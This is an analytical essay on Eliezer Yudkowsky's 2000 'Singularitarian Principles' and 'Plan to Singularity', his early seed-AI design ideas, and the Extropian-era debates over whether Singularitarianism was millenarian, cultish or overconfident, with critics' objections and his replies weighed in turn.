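# Yudkowsky's "Singularitarian Principles" (2000) and the charge of millenarianism

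## What the "Singularitarian Principles" and the plans around them proposed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, published *The Singularitarian Principles* on 1 January 2000, at the age of twenty. It lists nine principles for people who want to bring about the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by technology, and what follows from it. On the same day he published *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy for reaching it by about 2010. Both drew on "Coding a Transhuman AI", a technical text he began in 1998. In July 2000 he and two others founded the Singularity Institute to do the work.

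The idea was older than the programme. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The idea of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction novelist, found a ready audience on the Extropy Institute's email list, known as the Extropians list. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the group as techno-optimist, libertarian transhumanists (people who hope to move beyond human limits through technology) and lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler among its prominent members. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did, and a two-week open debate on the list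 followed that September, as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records.

In *LIST: Singularitarians* (April 1999), Yudkowsky announced a separate, more practical list with restricted membership. He cited complaints that the Extropians rarely discussed what to do now and that nobody talking there had the resources to do anything. He barred discussion of whether a given future is desirable in principle and referred it back to the Extropians. A third list, SL4, opened in February 2000. Its name means "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale Yudkowsky used to rank how startling an idea about future technology is. A participant's memoir, *My recollection of how this all got started*, describes SL4 as a split from the Extropians list for people who wanted to talk coherently about the most shocking material. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus"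 list rather than a "free speech" list, and he moderated it accordingly.

The surviving text of the Principles is version 1.0.2, which Yudkowsky revised on 19 April 2001. The wording of January 2000 no longer seems to circulate, and anyone who criticised the Principles in 2000 was reading an earlier version. In October 2000 Yudkowsky recommended the page to another Extropian in *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*, but added, after looking through it, that it needed revision. The passages on Friendly AI, his term for an AI designed to be benevolent towards humans, are the most likely additions. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he released version 0.9 of "Creating Friendly AI", his long treatment of the subject, one day before the revision.

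### The four principles that define a Singularitarian

In an early draft, Yudkowsky tried to make every principle a strict test that would apply even to an AI, but the principles then needed so many qualifications that most stopped being interesting. He kept four as definitions and offered the other five as descriptions of what most Singularitarians think.

The principle called Singularity allows a wide range of beliefs about the event, from nothing more than very fast economic growth that ends hunger to every human becoming a godlike being with a private network of universes. Yudkowsky thought these differences should barely affect what people do today. But he thought that people who try to imagine a far greater mind start to reshape themselves in its image.

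The principle of Activism makes "Singularitarian" a label for conduct instead of belief. steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, in *Singularitarianism*, credit Mark Plus with coining the term. Under the definition Yudkowsky inherited, a Singularitarian advocated the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. Yudkowsky required a Singularitarian to work to bring about the event itself. Someone who helps when a chance turns up satisfies the principle to 25 per cent, someone who looks for chances to 50 per cent, and someone who plans and creates them to 80 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and he immediately softened them by saying that the will behind the activity is what counts, since many Singularitarians were simply waiting for something to do. By this standard, a person who is certain that the Singularity is coming but does nothing about it is not a Singularitarian.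 Later writers have often used the word more loosely, for anyone who predicts a singularity.

The principle of Ultratechnology requires that the Singularity be a natural event with technological causes. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb was that pressing a button is technology and chanting a spell is magic. Greater-than-human intelligence therefore has to involve better hardware, and a new personal philosophy does not qualify. The principle of Globalism requires a Singularitarian to share everyone else's fate. Someone who hopes to be the first human mind copied into a computer and to leave the rest of humanity behind does not meet this requirement. A Singularitarian does not have to be altruistic. She can be "in it for the godhood", as long as she believes that godhood is open to all, and can even expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity, as long as she expects to die too.

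### The argument for haste

The case for acting quickly stands mainly under Solidarity, one of the five descriptive principles. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Creating a greater intelligence is a natural stage in the life of any intelligent species. If humanity survives another thousand years, someone will do it, whatever safeguards are in place.
2. A young species can also destroy itself, most probably in a war fought with nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules).
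3. Sooner or later, then, someone will build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people can choose only which comes first.
4. An intelligence can have a conscience, and a weapon cannot. The intelligence should come first.
5. Delay leaves these options as they were, while people now alive die of old age. Enforcing a delay would also take coercion, which would push the key technologies into secret programmes run by rogue states or terrorists.
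6. Humanity's best chance is therefore to create the Singularity as fast as possible.

Step 5 matters more to the argument than its place in the list suggests. Delay is pointless only if extra years would not improve the odds that the superintelligence turns out well. If they would, the lives lost to waiting must be weighed against a better chance for everyone who comes later, and the argument includes no such comparison. Step 4 has a similar gap. Yudkowsky wrote that "we can rely on it not being blindly destructive", yet under Apotheosis he accepted that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of humanity and might break people up for "spare atoms".

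He asked readers to suppose they knew for a fact that any superintelligence would exterminate them. This "Shiva-Singularity" might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, he wrote, because dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He ranked it far below the good outcome, and he recommended facing the thought partly so that it would lose its power to scare people. He did not predict this outcome, but the passage shows that human survival was not the text's final measure of success. Intelligence was closer to being that measure. On this view, if a superintelligence decided against humanity, perhaps it would be right, and humans who understood the issues as well as it did would agree.

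The principle of Intelligence explains so much deference. A Neanderthal could not have followed a modern argument about ethics, and Yudkowsky believed that he would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years. He concluded that deep arguments probably remained undiscovered, and that the best option was to create a mind able to find them.

The principle of nonsuppression concerns how Singularitarians should treat rival technologies. Yudkowsky opposed banning or regulating nanotechnology, even though he expected it to lead to "a planetwide and very short war". He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave development to rogue states and terrorist groups, and that transhumanists who feared AI and loved nanotechnology would retaliate in kind, so both sides would lose. He also thought that public alarm would spread, and that a law against one technology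 would make it easier to pass laws against the rest. Nobody, in his view, understood the future well enough to be trusted to steer it this way, himself included. He did favour stopping the spread of dangerous technologies once they exist, as with nuclear weapons, and he regarded any group that deliberately moved against one's own project as fair game.

### Religious language and the attempts to keep religion out

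The Apotheosis principle describes the best outcome and openly uses the vocabulary of salvation. Much of the rest of the document, especially the principles of Ultratechnology and Independence, counts against a religious reading.

| Subject | Passages that invite a religious reading | Passages meant to block one |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | "the true Utopia", with growth for every human being that goes on "forever" | "It's not a promise. It can never be a promise." |
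| The cause | A dream powerful enough to alter the mind that holds it | A "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event", with no role for fate or moral necessity |
| The task | Being "on track to heal this planet" and ending death, cruelty and poverty for good | Engineering, "not sitting in a circle chanting over a computer" |
| Devotion | "I may be a fanatic" | "I won't be a stupid fanatic"; "That's stupid" takes priority over ideology |
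| Authority | Principles written partly "to shape Singularitarians by shaping the meme" | The Principles "surely are not articles of faith", and neither Yudkowsky nor the Institute has authority over anyone |

The right-hand column rules out both the supernatural and obedience to a leader. The principle of independence goes furthest in rejecting obedience. Yudkowsky imagined Alice, who has money, funding Bob, who has a plan, and Bob hiring Carol, who has the skill. None of them owes the others gratitude or deference, because each is using the others to reach his or her own goal. He admitted that this principle reflected his personal philosophy more than the others did, and that nobody had yet seen how it would work in practice.

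Nothing in that column addresses the scale of Yudkowsky's hope or the relief it gave him. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day, and that because he was working to stop it, he could look any abused child or cancer patient in the eye. Religion in the sense of gods and miracles is firmly excluded, but a good deal remains of religion in the sense of expecting a total deliverance and finding a purpose in working towards it. Ultratechnology was also partly a rule about reputation. Yudkowsky did not object to Singularitarians with religious motives, provided they kept quiet about them and kept them out of the engineering. He wanted to protect the word's reputation because he expected "a lot of loonies" once the idea went public.

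Yudkowsky's followers did not always keep his distinctions. He had called the Singularity a possible outcome of causes, one that a catastrophe could prevent. Gordon Worley wrote in *Singularitarian FAQ* that Singularitarians view it as inevitable and about as close to Utopia as possible. He put the expected dates between "now" and around 2030, and added that if nothing had happened by then, a disaster had probably made it impossible. But he described the Principles as only Yudkowsky's ideas about how Singularitarians should be.

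### "Coding a Transhuman AI"

The Principles contain no engineering. For that, readers had to turn to an approximately half-finished text that Yudkowsky (1998) announced on the Extropians list in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, during the September 1998 debate. He credited the philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropy Institute, with provoking the text by questioning whether a human-level AI would lead to a superhuman one. He jokingly suggested alternative titles, including "Applied Theology 101" and "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". A Power is a godlike superintelligence.

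The central idea was the seed AI, which Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* defined as an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. It starts out less intelligent than a human, improves its own design, and uses the improved design to find further improvements until it passes human ability. Its building blocks were to be "domdules", or domain modules, each of which lets the AI represent one kind of subject matter, notice simple facts about it, understand how those facts serve a purpose, and invent new designs. The crucial domdule was a "codic cortex" that handled source code, the counterpart of the human visual cortex.

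More surprisingly, Yudkowsky did not think the AI needed any initial goals. It could start making decisions by assuming that in any choice one option is "most correct" (Yudkowsky, 1999, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*). In May 2000, when he issued version 2.0a, he announced that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky, 2000, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*). He later changed his mind about goals. By September, he thought programmers could supply default goals for the AI to use if there turned out to be no "meaning of life" to discover (Yudkowsky, 2000, *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP*). His confidence that this would work came mostly from introspection, since he had adopted the same arrangement in his own thinking and it had held together. In the same message, he resolved to write a page about Friendly AI at some point.

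### "The Plan to Singularity"

In June 1999, Yudkowsky was asked whether he had started building the seed AI whose design he had put on a web page. He replied, in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, that he needed massive hardware, open-source volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and a computing community with the will to do it. The Plan was his scheme for getting all three. Yudkowsky (2000) announced it to the Extropians in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, with the words "Welcome to the millennium" and a target date of 2010.

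He chose the date by estimating when each of several technologies would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He put artificial intelligence at 2020 and uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, at 2040, and gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010. Without intervention, nanotechnology, which he thought most likely to wipe out humanity, would therefore arrive about ten years before AI, which he thought could save it. Uploading was too far off to be finished in time, but AI was easier to invest in and speed up, so Yudkowsky proposed finishing it by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He stated that this was "not the most likely date" but a probable deadline. The date was therefore a target rather than a prophecy, and its soundness depended on his forecast for nanotechnology.

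The reasoning behind this was a version of expected value, in which one multiplies the probability of each possible future by its worth, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity, while for another action the chances are 20 and 45 per cent. If every other future counts as zero, the riskier action wins only when the Singularity is more than twice as good as the war is bad. Yudkowsky said he had never actually done the arithmetic, and that estimates accurate to within an order of magnitude were enough to give clear advice.

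Yudkowsky wanted to create an AI industry to meet the deadline. He argued that no single project had the resources to write a whole mind, so volunteers should develop the core AI architecture, "Aicore", as open-source software, as they had developed Linux. Early versions would help ordinary companies write and debug their programs. By his figure, information technology took half of all capital spending in the United States, and he expected a significant cut in development costs to draw in firms with their own money and ideas. A new programming language called Flare would support the effort, though it had no finished design at the time and Yudkowsky confessed to "aggravated vaporware" for describing it. The sequence would end with Elisson, the seed AI, and then "Transcendence".

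Yudkowsky guessed that about $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would sustain it for three years, and he hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would fund it later. He thought Singularitarians should oppose attempts to regulate AI. If regulation passed, they should evade the rules by moving the project to Australia or China or, in the worst case, by going underground with anonymous contributors.

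### What the founding of the Institute changed

The Plan called for a nonprofit organisation, which Yudkowsky did not want to run. He had been looking into the practicalities since at least September 1999, when he asked the Extropians in *History of ExI and Foresight?* how earlier institutes had found their money and volunteers. On 27 July 2000 Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated mission, according to Timelines, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

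Five weeks later Yudkowsky marked large parts of the Plan obsolete. He explained in a note at the top that the AI industry might be unnecessary and that the Institute did not intend to work by open source. Instead, a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages, a plan that replaced the whole technological timeline. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, set out in the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", which suggested that building it might take fewer resources than he had thought. The old strategy remained as a fallback.

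The revision made the programme much simpler and narrower. Under the original scheme, thousands of outside programmers and companies would have used the early systems and found out whether the design ideas worked, long before anyone attempted a seed AI. The private team would have no such trial, so more depended on the theory being right. The Institute did start developing the Flare language in July 2001, three months after it began accepting tax-deductible donations, and cancelled it in 2003.

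## The charge that it was a millenarian faith or a cult, and the replies

Extropians were comparing the Singularity to a religion three years before Yudkowsky published the Principles. Later critics called the idea millenarian, meaning that its believers expect a sudden, total and imminent change of the world that brings salvation, as in the Christian hope of a thousand-year kingdom. The comparison mixes up three complaints: that the idea makes people passive, that people believe it out of religious longing, and that the group around Yudkowsky behaves like a cult. Each complaint could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

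### Does the idea make people passive?

The argument began over cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. At the end of November 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, told the Extropians list that revival would happen after the Singularity, when all costs would be "effectively zero". "I HATE THIS SILLY MEME!" wrote the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg (1996) in *Re: Suspended Animation*. He complained of "singularity-worship" and saw no more support for the Singularity than for the inevitability of the dictatorship of the proletariat. He asked anyone with better evidence for a well-researched paper. He mainly objected to confusing estimates with speculation, since one could work out roughly what repairing a frozen cell would take but not what a singularity would take.

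Other subscribers raised religion and idleness the same day. In *Singularity-worship*, Eric Watt Forste (1996) pretended to confuse the Singularity with the Rapture, when Christ takes believers up to heaven in some Protestant teaching. He thought the idea "really is just science fiction stuff", since no one agreed on what it was, when it would happen or whether it would be good. James Rogers called it an "easy way out" and recommended acting as though it would never happen, if only to get things done.

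In the best-known line of the thread, someone warned that the Singularity looks like the sort of idea that breeds "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky later credited the line to Sandberg from memory, but it is not in Sandberg's message. The likelier source is Max More, the head of the movement. When Yudkowsky quoted the line on 2 December, he named no one, but he addressed his reply to "my good Lyle and More". He also quoted a call for critical thinking and hard work. In *Go "Old Farts" Go!*, Hanson (1996) quotes another subscriber, Hal Finney, who agreed with "Max's general point" and wanted to add critical thinking to the Extropian Principles.

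Yudkowsky answered that people had to solve some problems before the Singularity, such as artificial intelligence and the enhancement of human intelligence. Smarter minds would solve the rest afterwards, including the revival of frozen patients. He wanted to create those minds as soon as possible, and asked how anyone could get "from there to inactivity". Peter McCluskey found the idea one of the strongest motivators, because in a sudden transition one person might make the difference between friendly and hostile machines. Sandberg guessed that so much responsibility would instead frighten 95 per cent of people, who would probably ask their politicians to prevent the transition, though neither he nor McCluskey had any data.

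McCluskey then conceded that the idea made him more complacent about a few things, such as cryonics research. "The harm's done, already", replied Eugene Leitl, who thought the field so short of scientists that a single competent recruit would make a large difference. Paul Wakfer, who was raising money for such research, called it "insane" for people who wanted to see the future to do virtually nothing for cryonics. McCluskey defended waiting as an investment decision. If semiconductor stocks would double his money in five years, he argued, it might be better to give $2,000 then than $1,000 now. Wakfer pointed out that this fails if the investor dies in the meantime and the missing $1,000 would have paid for the advance needed to save him.

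This charge is stronger than the charge of idleness, because someone can work hard for the Singularity and still neglect everything she expects it to make unnecessary. If it comes late, or never, the neglect may harm other people. Yudkowsky's sorting of problems does not answer this charge, because he uses it to recommend the neglect.

Yudkowsky (1997) did concede the simpler charge. In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, he told the list that the idea of the Singularity "CAN lead to passivity", and he asked for advice on presenting it better. He had found it "truly fantastic" that anyone could read about the Singularity and then sit back and wait. But a professor who had read and liked "Staring", his essay on the Singularity, remarked that he might as well retire, since his work on more efficient chickens would soon be obsolete. Yudkowsky asked whether feeding more people would help bring the Singularity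 about, and the professor agreed and decided to carry on.

The case of one professor who changed his mind within a minute shows that the effect exists, but it is very little evidence of how common the effect is. Yudkowsky's concession still has some weight because he volunteered it even though it counts against his own position.

The Activism principle, which he published more than two years later, reads like an answer to his own request for advice. A Singularitarian now had to work for the Singularity, so a professor who retired to wait for it would not qualify. Redefining the word does not resolve the problem, because it changes who may use the name but not how the idea affects everyone else. The principle is more useful as an instruction, because new believers learn from it that they have something to do. The new meaning was slow to catch on, however. On 6 January 2000, five days after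 the Principles appeared, More told the Extropians, without mentioning work, that "believing in a Singularity" had to be a core belief for anyone who used the label.

Nobody could fairly accuse Yudkowsky himself of passively waiting for the Singularity, but activism would not have satisfied Sandberg, whose complaint was about evidence. In January 1999 Sandberg was still calling the Singularity with a capital S "a meme gone bad" and asking for better analyses of the future.

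### Does belief in it come from religious longing?

Some of the early comparisons were jokes about vocabulary. Yudkowsky had argued that a sufficiently intelligent "Power" would question its goals and search for the meaning of life. Hara Ra, another subscriber, observed that replacing "Powers" with "God" turns the thread into theology. E. Shaun Russell noticed that "singularity" could replace "end" in the doomsayers' slogan "The end is near." These jokes point out a resemblance to religion, but showing that religion explains why people believe in the singularity takes a further argument, which James Hughes offered in January 2002.

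Hughes taught public policy at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, and sat on the executive committee of the World Transhumanist Association, a politically broader rival to the Extropy Institute. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2002) urged transhumanists to abandon their anarcho-capitalist roots and use democratic government to make new technologies safe and fair. Hughes aimed the essay's remarks on the Singularity at the Extropians. Yudkowsky replied the same day on behalf of the Principles and the Singularity Institute, though Hughes was not criticising either.

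| Hughes on the Extropians | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|
| They wave off catastrophic risks as fixable or as worth the reward, because most of them believe in the Singularity. | In the list's debate on defences against runaway nanotechnology, he could claim to have been the most worried. |
| The Singularity is an abrupt break in social life, brought on by several technologies together. | It is whatever follows from greater-than-human intelligence in any form. |
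| Its roots lie in a "transcultural millenarian impulse". It is a "techno-Rapture" for alienated and relatively powerless enthusiasts. | The work Hughes cites for this, by a scholar named Bozeman, mentions the Singularity in passing and gives no evidence of a connection. |
| It appeals to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it requires no collective action. | "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" |
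| It will raise up a technical elite and most likely wipe out everybody else. | The Principles and the Institute's other writings contradict this. He could think of only two people who had voiced such views, and they had found little agreement. |

Yudkowsky's last reply is his best, because the Globalism principle rules out a Rapture for the technically skilled. The joke about sweaters is less conclusive, because Hughes wanted public action through governments, not a small private research team. The reply about risk is weaker still. Yudkowsky did worry about catastrophe, but *The Plan to Singularity* had explained when to accept a higher chance of nanotechnological war in exchange for a better chance of the Singularity. That comes close to what Hughes described as "acceptable risks given the tremendous rewards".

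Yudkowsky argued that believers in the Singularity give specific technical reasons, so a critic must show that those reasons are insufficient before claiming that it takes religious fervour to explain the belief. He also argued that the age of a wish is not evidence against a technology that would fulfil it. People had always wanted to fly and had told stories about winged angels, and the Wright brothers still built a working aeroplane. Yudkowsky thought the wish to live forever might also be fulfilled.

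This is correct as a point about truth, since the Singularity could happen even if everyone who expects it does so for bad reasons. But the origin of a belief can still affect how far an outsider should trust the believers. If they would have believed without good arguments, their confidence is not evidence, and it makes sense to check whether their wishes have led them to forecast a Singularity that is too soon, too complete or too benign. The Wright brothers analogy also gives the Singularity no positive support, because it picks out a wish that came true. The alchemists' search for an elixir of life is an equally good example of a wish that did not.

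The demand that critics deal with the technical arguments first is fair when a critic says the Singularity will not happen. It seems less fair when a sociologist asks why the idea attracts the people it does, because a well-supported idea can also attract people for poor reasons. Hughes needed evidence of a cause and offered little. Robert Geraci later made the scholarly version of the claim in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. He attributes the belief in transcendently intelligent computers and uploaded minds to the pervasive apocalyptic beliefs of Jewish and Christian culture, and observes that other approaches are common in Japan. This is the right kind of evidence, because if people with much the same computers expect different things from them, culture probably explains part of the difference, though it still would not show what led any particular person to the belief.

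In the 1996 thread, Yudkowsky wrote that he derived his views from his experience of minds above and below his own level, and "not from the tradition of the Apocalypse". He had read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and concluded that he would never match its author. He had also spent days on a faulty program while taking Prozac, which he thought had switched off his creative abilities, and then fixed it in about fifteen minutes once they returned. He asked the list to imagine that difference a few hundred times larger. This reasoning is not religious, but it differs from the specific technical arguments he appealed to in 2002. He also told his critics that every argument they could muster came from a "merely human mind". That reply would dismiss any objection, including a good one, and people who saw belief in the Singularity as a faith could reasonably have cited it as evidence.

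Hughes answered the first reply amicably, saying he wished he had paid more attention to Yudkowsky's "good work" before writing. He said he had not put time into studying the Institute's material because he had seen no explicit political viewpoint in it. He called "millennial" a "sociological observation not an epithet", admitted to having millennial longings himself, and gave Marxism as an example of how atheists express them. He added that even if the Singularity had a sound technical basis, old traditions could still influence how people respond to it.

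He then distinguished between two kinds of millennialist, which his essay had not done. Premillennialists, who he said were the most common kind, expect most of humanity to perish in the tribulations while the elect are taken up. Postmillennialists believe people have to establish the kingdom themselves by working hard to improve this world. He placed Yudkowsky among the postmillennialists.

Yudkowsky did not take the comparison as a compliment. He replied that if Hughes meant a universal human hope for a better world, he should call it something else, because "millennial apocalyptism" sounded like one particular cultural tradition. He quoted Hughes's essay to show that it had used the term to explain beliefs Hughes considered false and harmful. He wrote that a real Singularity needed no help from millennial traditions, and that when someone on SL4 occasionally appealed to them, he rejected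 this as harmful.

Yudkowsky was right about the essay. It goes beyond observation by attributing a supposed carelessness about risk to a religious impulse. But Hughes's second attempt describes the Principles fairly well. As in postmillennialism, a Singularitarian must work for the change, and everyone is meant to share in it. The comparison fits less well at two points. Postmillennialists are sure that the kingdom will come, whereas Yudkowsky allowed that a catastrophe could prevent the Singularity and that superintelligences might destroy humanity. And in the Principles, humans work to build a greater mind that then does most of the rescuing, which is closer to the premillennial hope of help from a higher being.

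Hughes later used that last feature in his criticism. By 2012 he was calling the Institute the "messianic" version of Singularitarianism, a semi-monastic project to build a machine that would protect humanity from other machines, which he regarded as magical thinking. He now knew what the Institute was working on, so the excuse of January 2002 no longer applied. He also wrote that most Singularitarians believe the technology advances independently of human choices. That may be true of followers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil and his curves of accelerating progress, but Yudkowsky had asked the opposite of Singularitarians.

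### Did the group behave like a cult?

Journalists had called the Extropians a cult before Yudkowsky was well known among them. McClellan's *The Tomorrow People* (1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, described "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". On the Extropians' mailing list, the unease in late 1996 was about recruitment. Yudkowsky was planning a document to spread the idea of the Singularity, with the "sole goal" that it "infect a majority of the human race ASAP". He wanted to leave out the word "Extropian" because he was packaging the idea, "not the cult phenomenon". Damien Sullivan replied that some people might find the strong form of the Singularity more cultish than Extropianism in general.

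The next day Lyle Burkhead (1996), the "Lyle" of Yudkowsky's reply, explained in *THIS IS NOT PHILOSOPHY! THIS IS* that he was thinking of leaving because he was uncomfortable among "believers who want to propagate their meme". But he considered Yudkowsky a much more reasonable correspondent than some others on the list. Hanson saw the same exchanges as a sign of health. He loved that when somebody posted an enthusiastic analysis, others would point out the holes in it. Eagerness to convert people is common to cults, political parties and charities. A cult in the usual sense also needs a leader whom members cannot safely contradict, and the later accusations come closer to describing such a leader.

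In September 2000 the Singularitarians were discussing what to call themselves, and one of them, John Smart, had requested a formal vote between "Singularitarians" and "Singularians". John Grigg suggested "Eliezerarians", with a winking face. "Wash out your mouth with soap, Grigg!" Yudkowsky answered. "This is not a cult." He wrote that he had no authority over any other Singularitarian, and that if people cared what he thought, it was only because they were "walking in the same direction". He referred Grigg to the principle of Independence.

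A denial from the supposed leader proves little, since a real cult leader would deny it too. The Independence principle is somewhat better evidence, because it gave every reader a text to quote against Yudkowsky if he ever started giving orders. Smart's request for a vote also suggests that at least one member did not think the name was Yudkowsky's to decide.

In January 2001, the British science fiction writer Charlie Stross asked why people associated Extropianism with such unmitigated optimism that some circles treated it as a joke. Yudkowsky blamed reporters who had not done their homework, and he brought up the word "cult" himself. He allowed that Extropianism might be an "ideology", but said that calling it a cult was like calling the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, a nationwide conspiracy. The exchange is only loosely relevant here, because neither man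 was discussing the Principles and Yudkowsky was defending a movement from which he had already partly separated his own.

Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism who wrote the blog *Amor Mundi*, used the language of cults more freely. He criticised what he called "superlative" talk about technology, which he thought turned practical questions, such as health care or network security, into dreams of transcendence. A 2007 post on the blog, *superlative summary*, lists his criticisms and a sympathiser's replies. The sympathiser agreed that libertarian dogmatists were common among transhumanists and frustrating to deal with, but did not share their ideology and so had little interest in defending it. Their more serious disagreement was over priorities, and people can disagree about those without belonging to a cult. Carrico wanted to solve immediate problems and leave more to future generations,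 while the sympathiser was persuaded by Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk should come first.

The most serious accusation came from Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who taught mathematics and physics at Wells College in New York State. On the SL4 mailing list in 2005 and 2006, he argued that the Institute was wrong to assume that a "utility function", a fixed measure of how good each outcome is, would drive an advanced AI. He thought that design might be too unstable ever to reach human-level intelligence, and that a different kind of motivation might be stable and safe. In 2006 Yudkowsky denounced him, banned him from the list and, by Loosemore's account, forbade further discussion of him there. In 2012 Loosemore called the Institute a "cult-like" community that ruthlessly suppressed dissent, and he complained of six years of attacks by its supporters.

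Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, said that Loosemore's dishonesty had led to the ban, which Loosemore denied. Loosemore had also complained of censorship on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded later. Muehlhauser replied that readers had voted the comments down, which hides them behind a click without deleting them, and that the same readers had voted up his own strong disagreements with Yudkowsky.

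Some people with less at stake blamed both men. One reader who went back through the SL4 argument thought it obnoxious of Loosemore to demand an outside adjudicator for a scientific question. But the same reader thought Loosemore had done nothing to deserve a ban, and that Yudkowsky should not have used a moderator's power against his own opponent. A subscriber who had seen many of the emails recalled that Loosemore disagreed often and undiplomatically but was obviously not the stupid troll Yudkowsky made him out to be.

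On this evidence Yudkowsky abused his position at least once. He was SL4's founder, chief theorist and moderator, and the Independence principle did not protect a member who fell out with him. It is much harder to conclude from this that he led a cult. Loosemore went on publishing about AI and arguing with the Institute's supporters in public. The same subscriber recalled that traffic on SL4 dropped for months after the ban, and that many people moved to a new list run by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

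## The charge that the programme was overconfident and dangerous, and the replies

Some of Yudkowsky's critics agreed that machines could become far more intelligent than people, but doubted his design, his dates, or his judgement about who could safely build such a machine. Most of them wrote to the Extropians list. They attacked his technical writings, his forecasts or Yudkowsky himself, and hardly ever the Principles.

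### Could a machine have a sense for code?

In May 2000, two days after Yudkowsky announced version 2.0a of "Coding a Transhuman AI", Hal Finney objected to its most distinctive component, the codic cortex. The human visual cortex turns signals from the eye into edges and shapes before a person starts to think about them. A codic cortex would similarly let the AI perceive a loop or a missing check in a program directly, whereas a human programmer has to work it out line by line.

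Finney wrote that he had never understood this. It reminded him of the "watchmakers" in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novels, animals that tinker with machines by instinct. When they get loose on a human ship, they rebuild a coffee maker so that it makes the best coffee imaginable, though they have never tasted coffee. Finney found them utterly implausible, because improving a device requires knowing what it does. For the same reason, he thought a codic cortex could only parse code and make local improvements. Optimising compilers could already do that, speeding up human-written code as they translated it into machine instructions.

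Suppose an online shop has a program that sorts a million prices from lowest to highest and displays the first one. An optimising compiler can make each step of the sort faster without any information about what the prices are for. A better tool might detect that the program uses only the first item, and replace the sort, which takes roughly 20 million comparisons, with a single pass that keeps track of the lowest price so far and takes about one million. But if the list includes sold-out products, the program is wrong, because the shop wants to show customers the cheapest thing they can buy. Nothing in the code reveals this mistake, so fixing it requires knowing what the display is for.

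Dan Fabulich replied to Finney the same day that a fragment of a brain could do part of the work if the rest of the brain gave it a task. He argued that the coffee maker's improvers had only the goal of good coffee, while programmers would specify in detail, much of it by hand, what the AI should maximise. He also quoted Yudkowsky's argument that intelligence consists of many modules with different jobs. An AI could treat one module as a separate program with a clear task and improve it without facing the vague instruction to make itself more intelligent. But Fabulich sometimes wondered whether Yudkowsky was just claiming that superhuman AI would be easy once people had hand-coded an ordinary one. He admitted that this could be "strongly doubted".

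Finney did not think this answered him, and asked again what exactly the cortex would do and how powerful and intelligent it would be. Fabulich said that it would write code to specifications from the rest of the AI, and Matt Gingell pointed out that this sounded like a compiler. Billy Brown, who had found none of the answers very informative, suggested that the AI would start by writing code the way people do, then acquire specialised tools one at a time, such as a system for modelling software components or a short-term memory that could hold more than five to seven things at once.

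In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) contradicted his defender: "A codic cortex doesn't write code. It sees code." It might detect that a program follows a pointer (a stored memory address) without checking that the address is valid. It could build up a picture of what each line does by running it on a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones. Other parts of the mind would then think about usefulness. An optimising compiler would therefore not count as a codic cortex. Nor would Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it examined individual boards without detecting features that recurred across them.

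This makes the idea clearer, but it also concedes most of what Finney said. Yudkowsky wrote that a sensory modality by itself is "helpless". In the shop example, a codic cortex might detect that the program ignores most of the sorted list, but knowledge of the sold-out products would have to come from elsewhere. The hard problem now lay in the layers of the mind that form concepts and goals, and Yudkowsky had no working version of those either.

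### Dates and self-confidence

On 30 August 2000 Al Billings told the list that life after "the mythical singularity", as some people painted it, resembled religious doctrine. Yudkowsky took this as an attack on his chosen field and life's work, and paraphrased it as the claim that the Singularity was "pie-in-the-sky". Billings asked whether Yudkowsky knew everything about the human mind and consciousness, and when he would collect his Nobel Prize. Yudkowsky answered that he knew "enough about intelligence to take a shot at building one from scratch". He argued that a physicist does not know everything about physics either, and that incomplete knowledge did not prevent firm judgements about the things one did know. He added that there was no Nobel Prize for cognitive science, but that if there were, he saw nothing particularly implausible about winning it.

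Yudkowsky was right that a builder does not need complete knowledge. But physicists can make firm judgements because experiments support them, and he had a month-old institute and no program to test his theory on.

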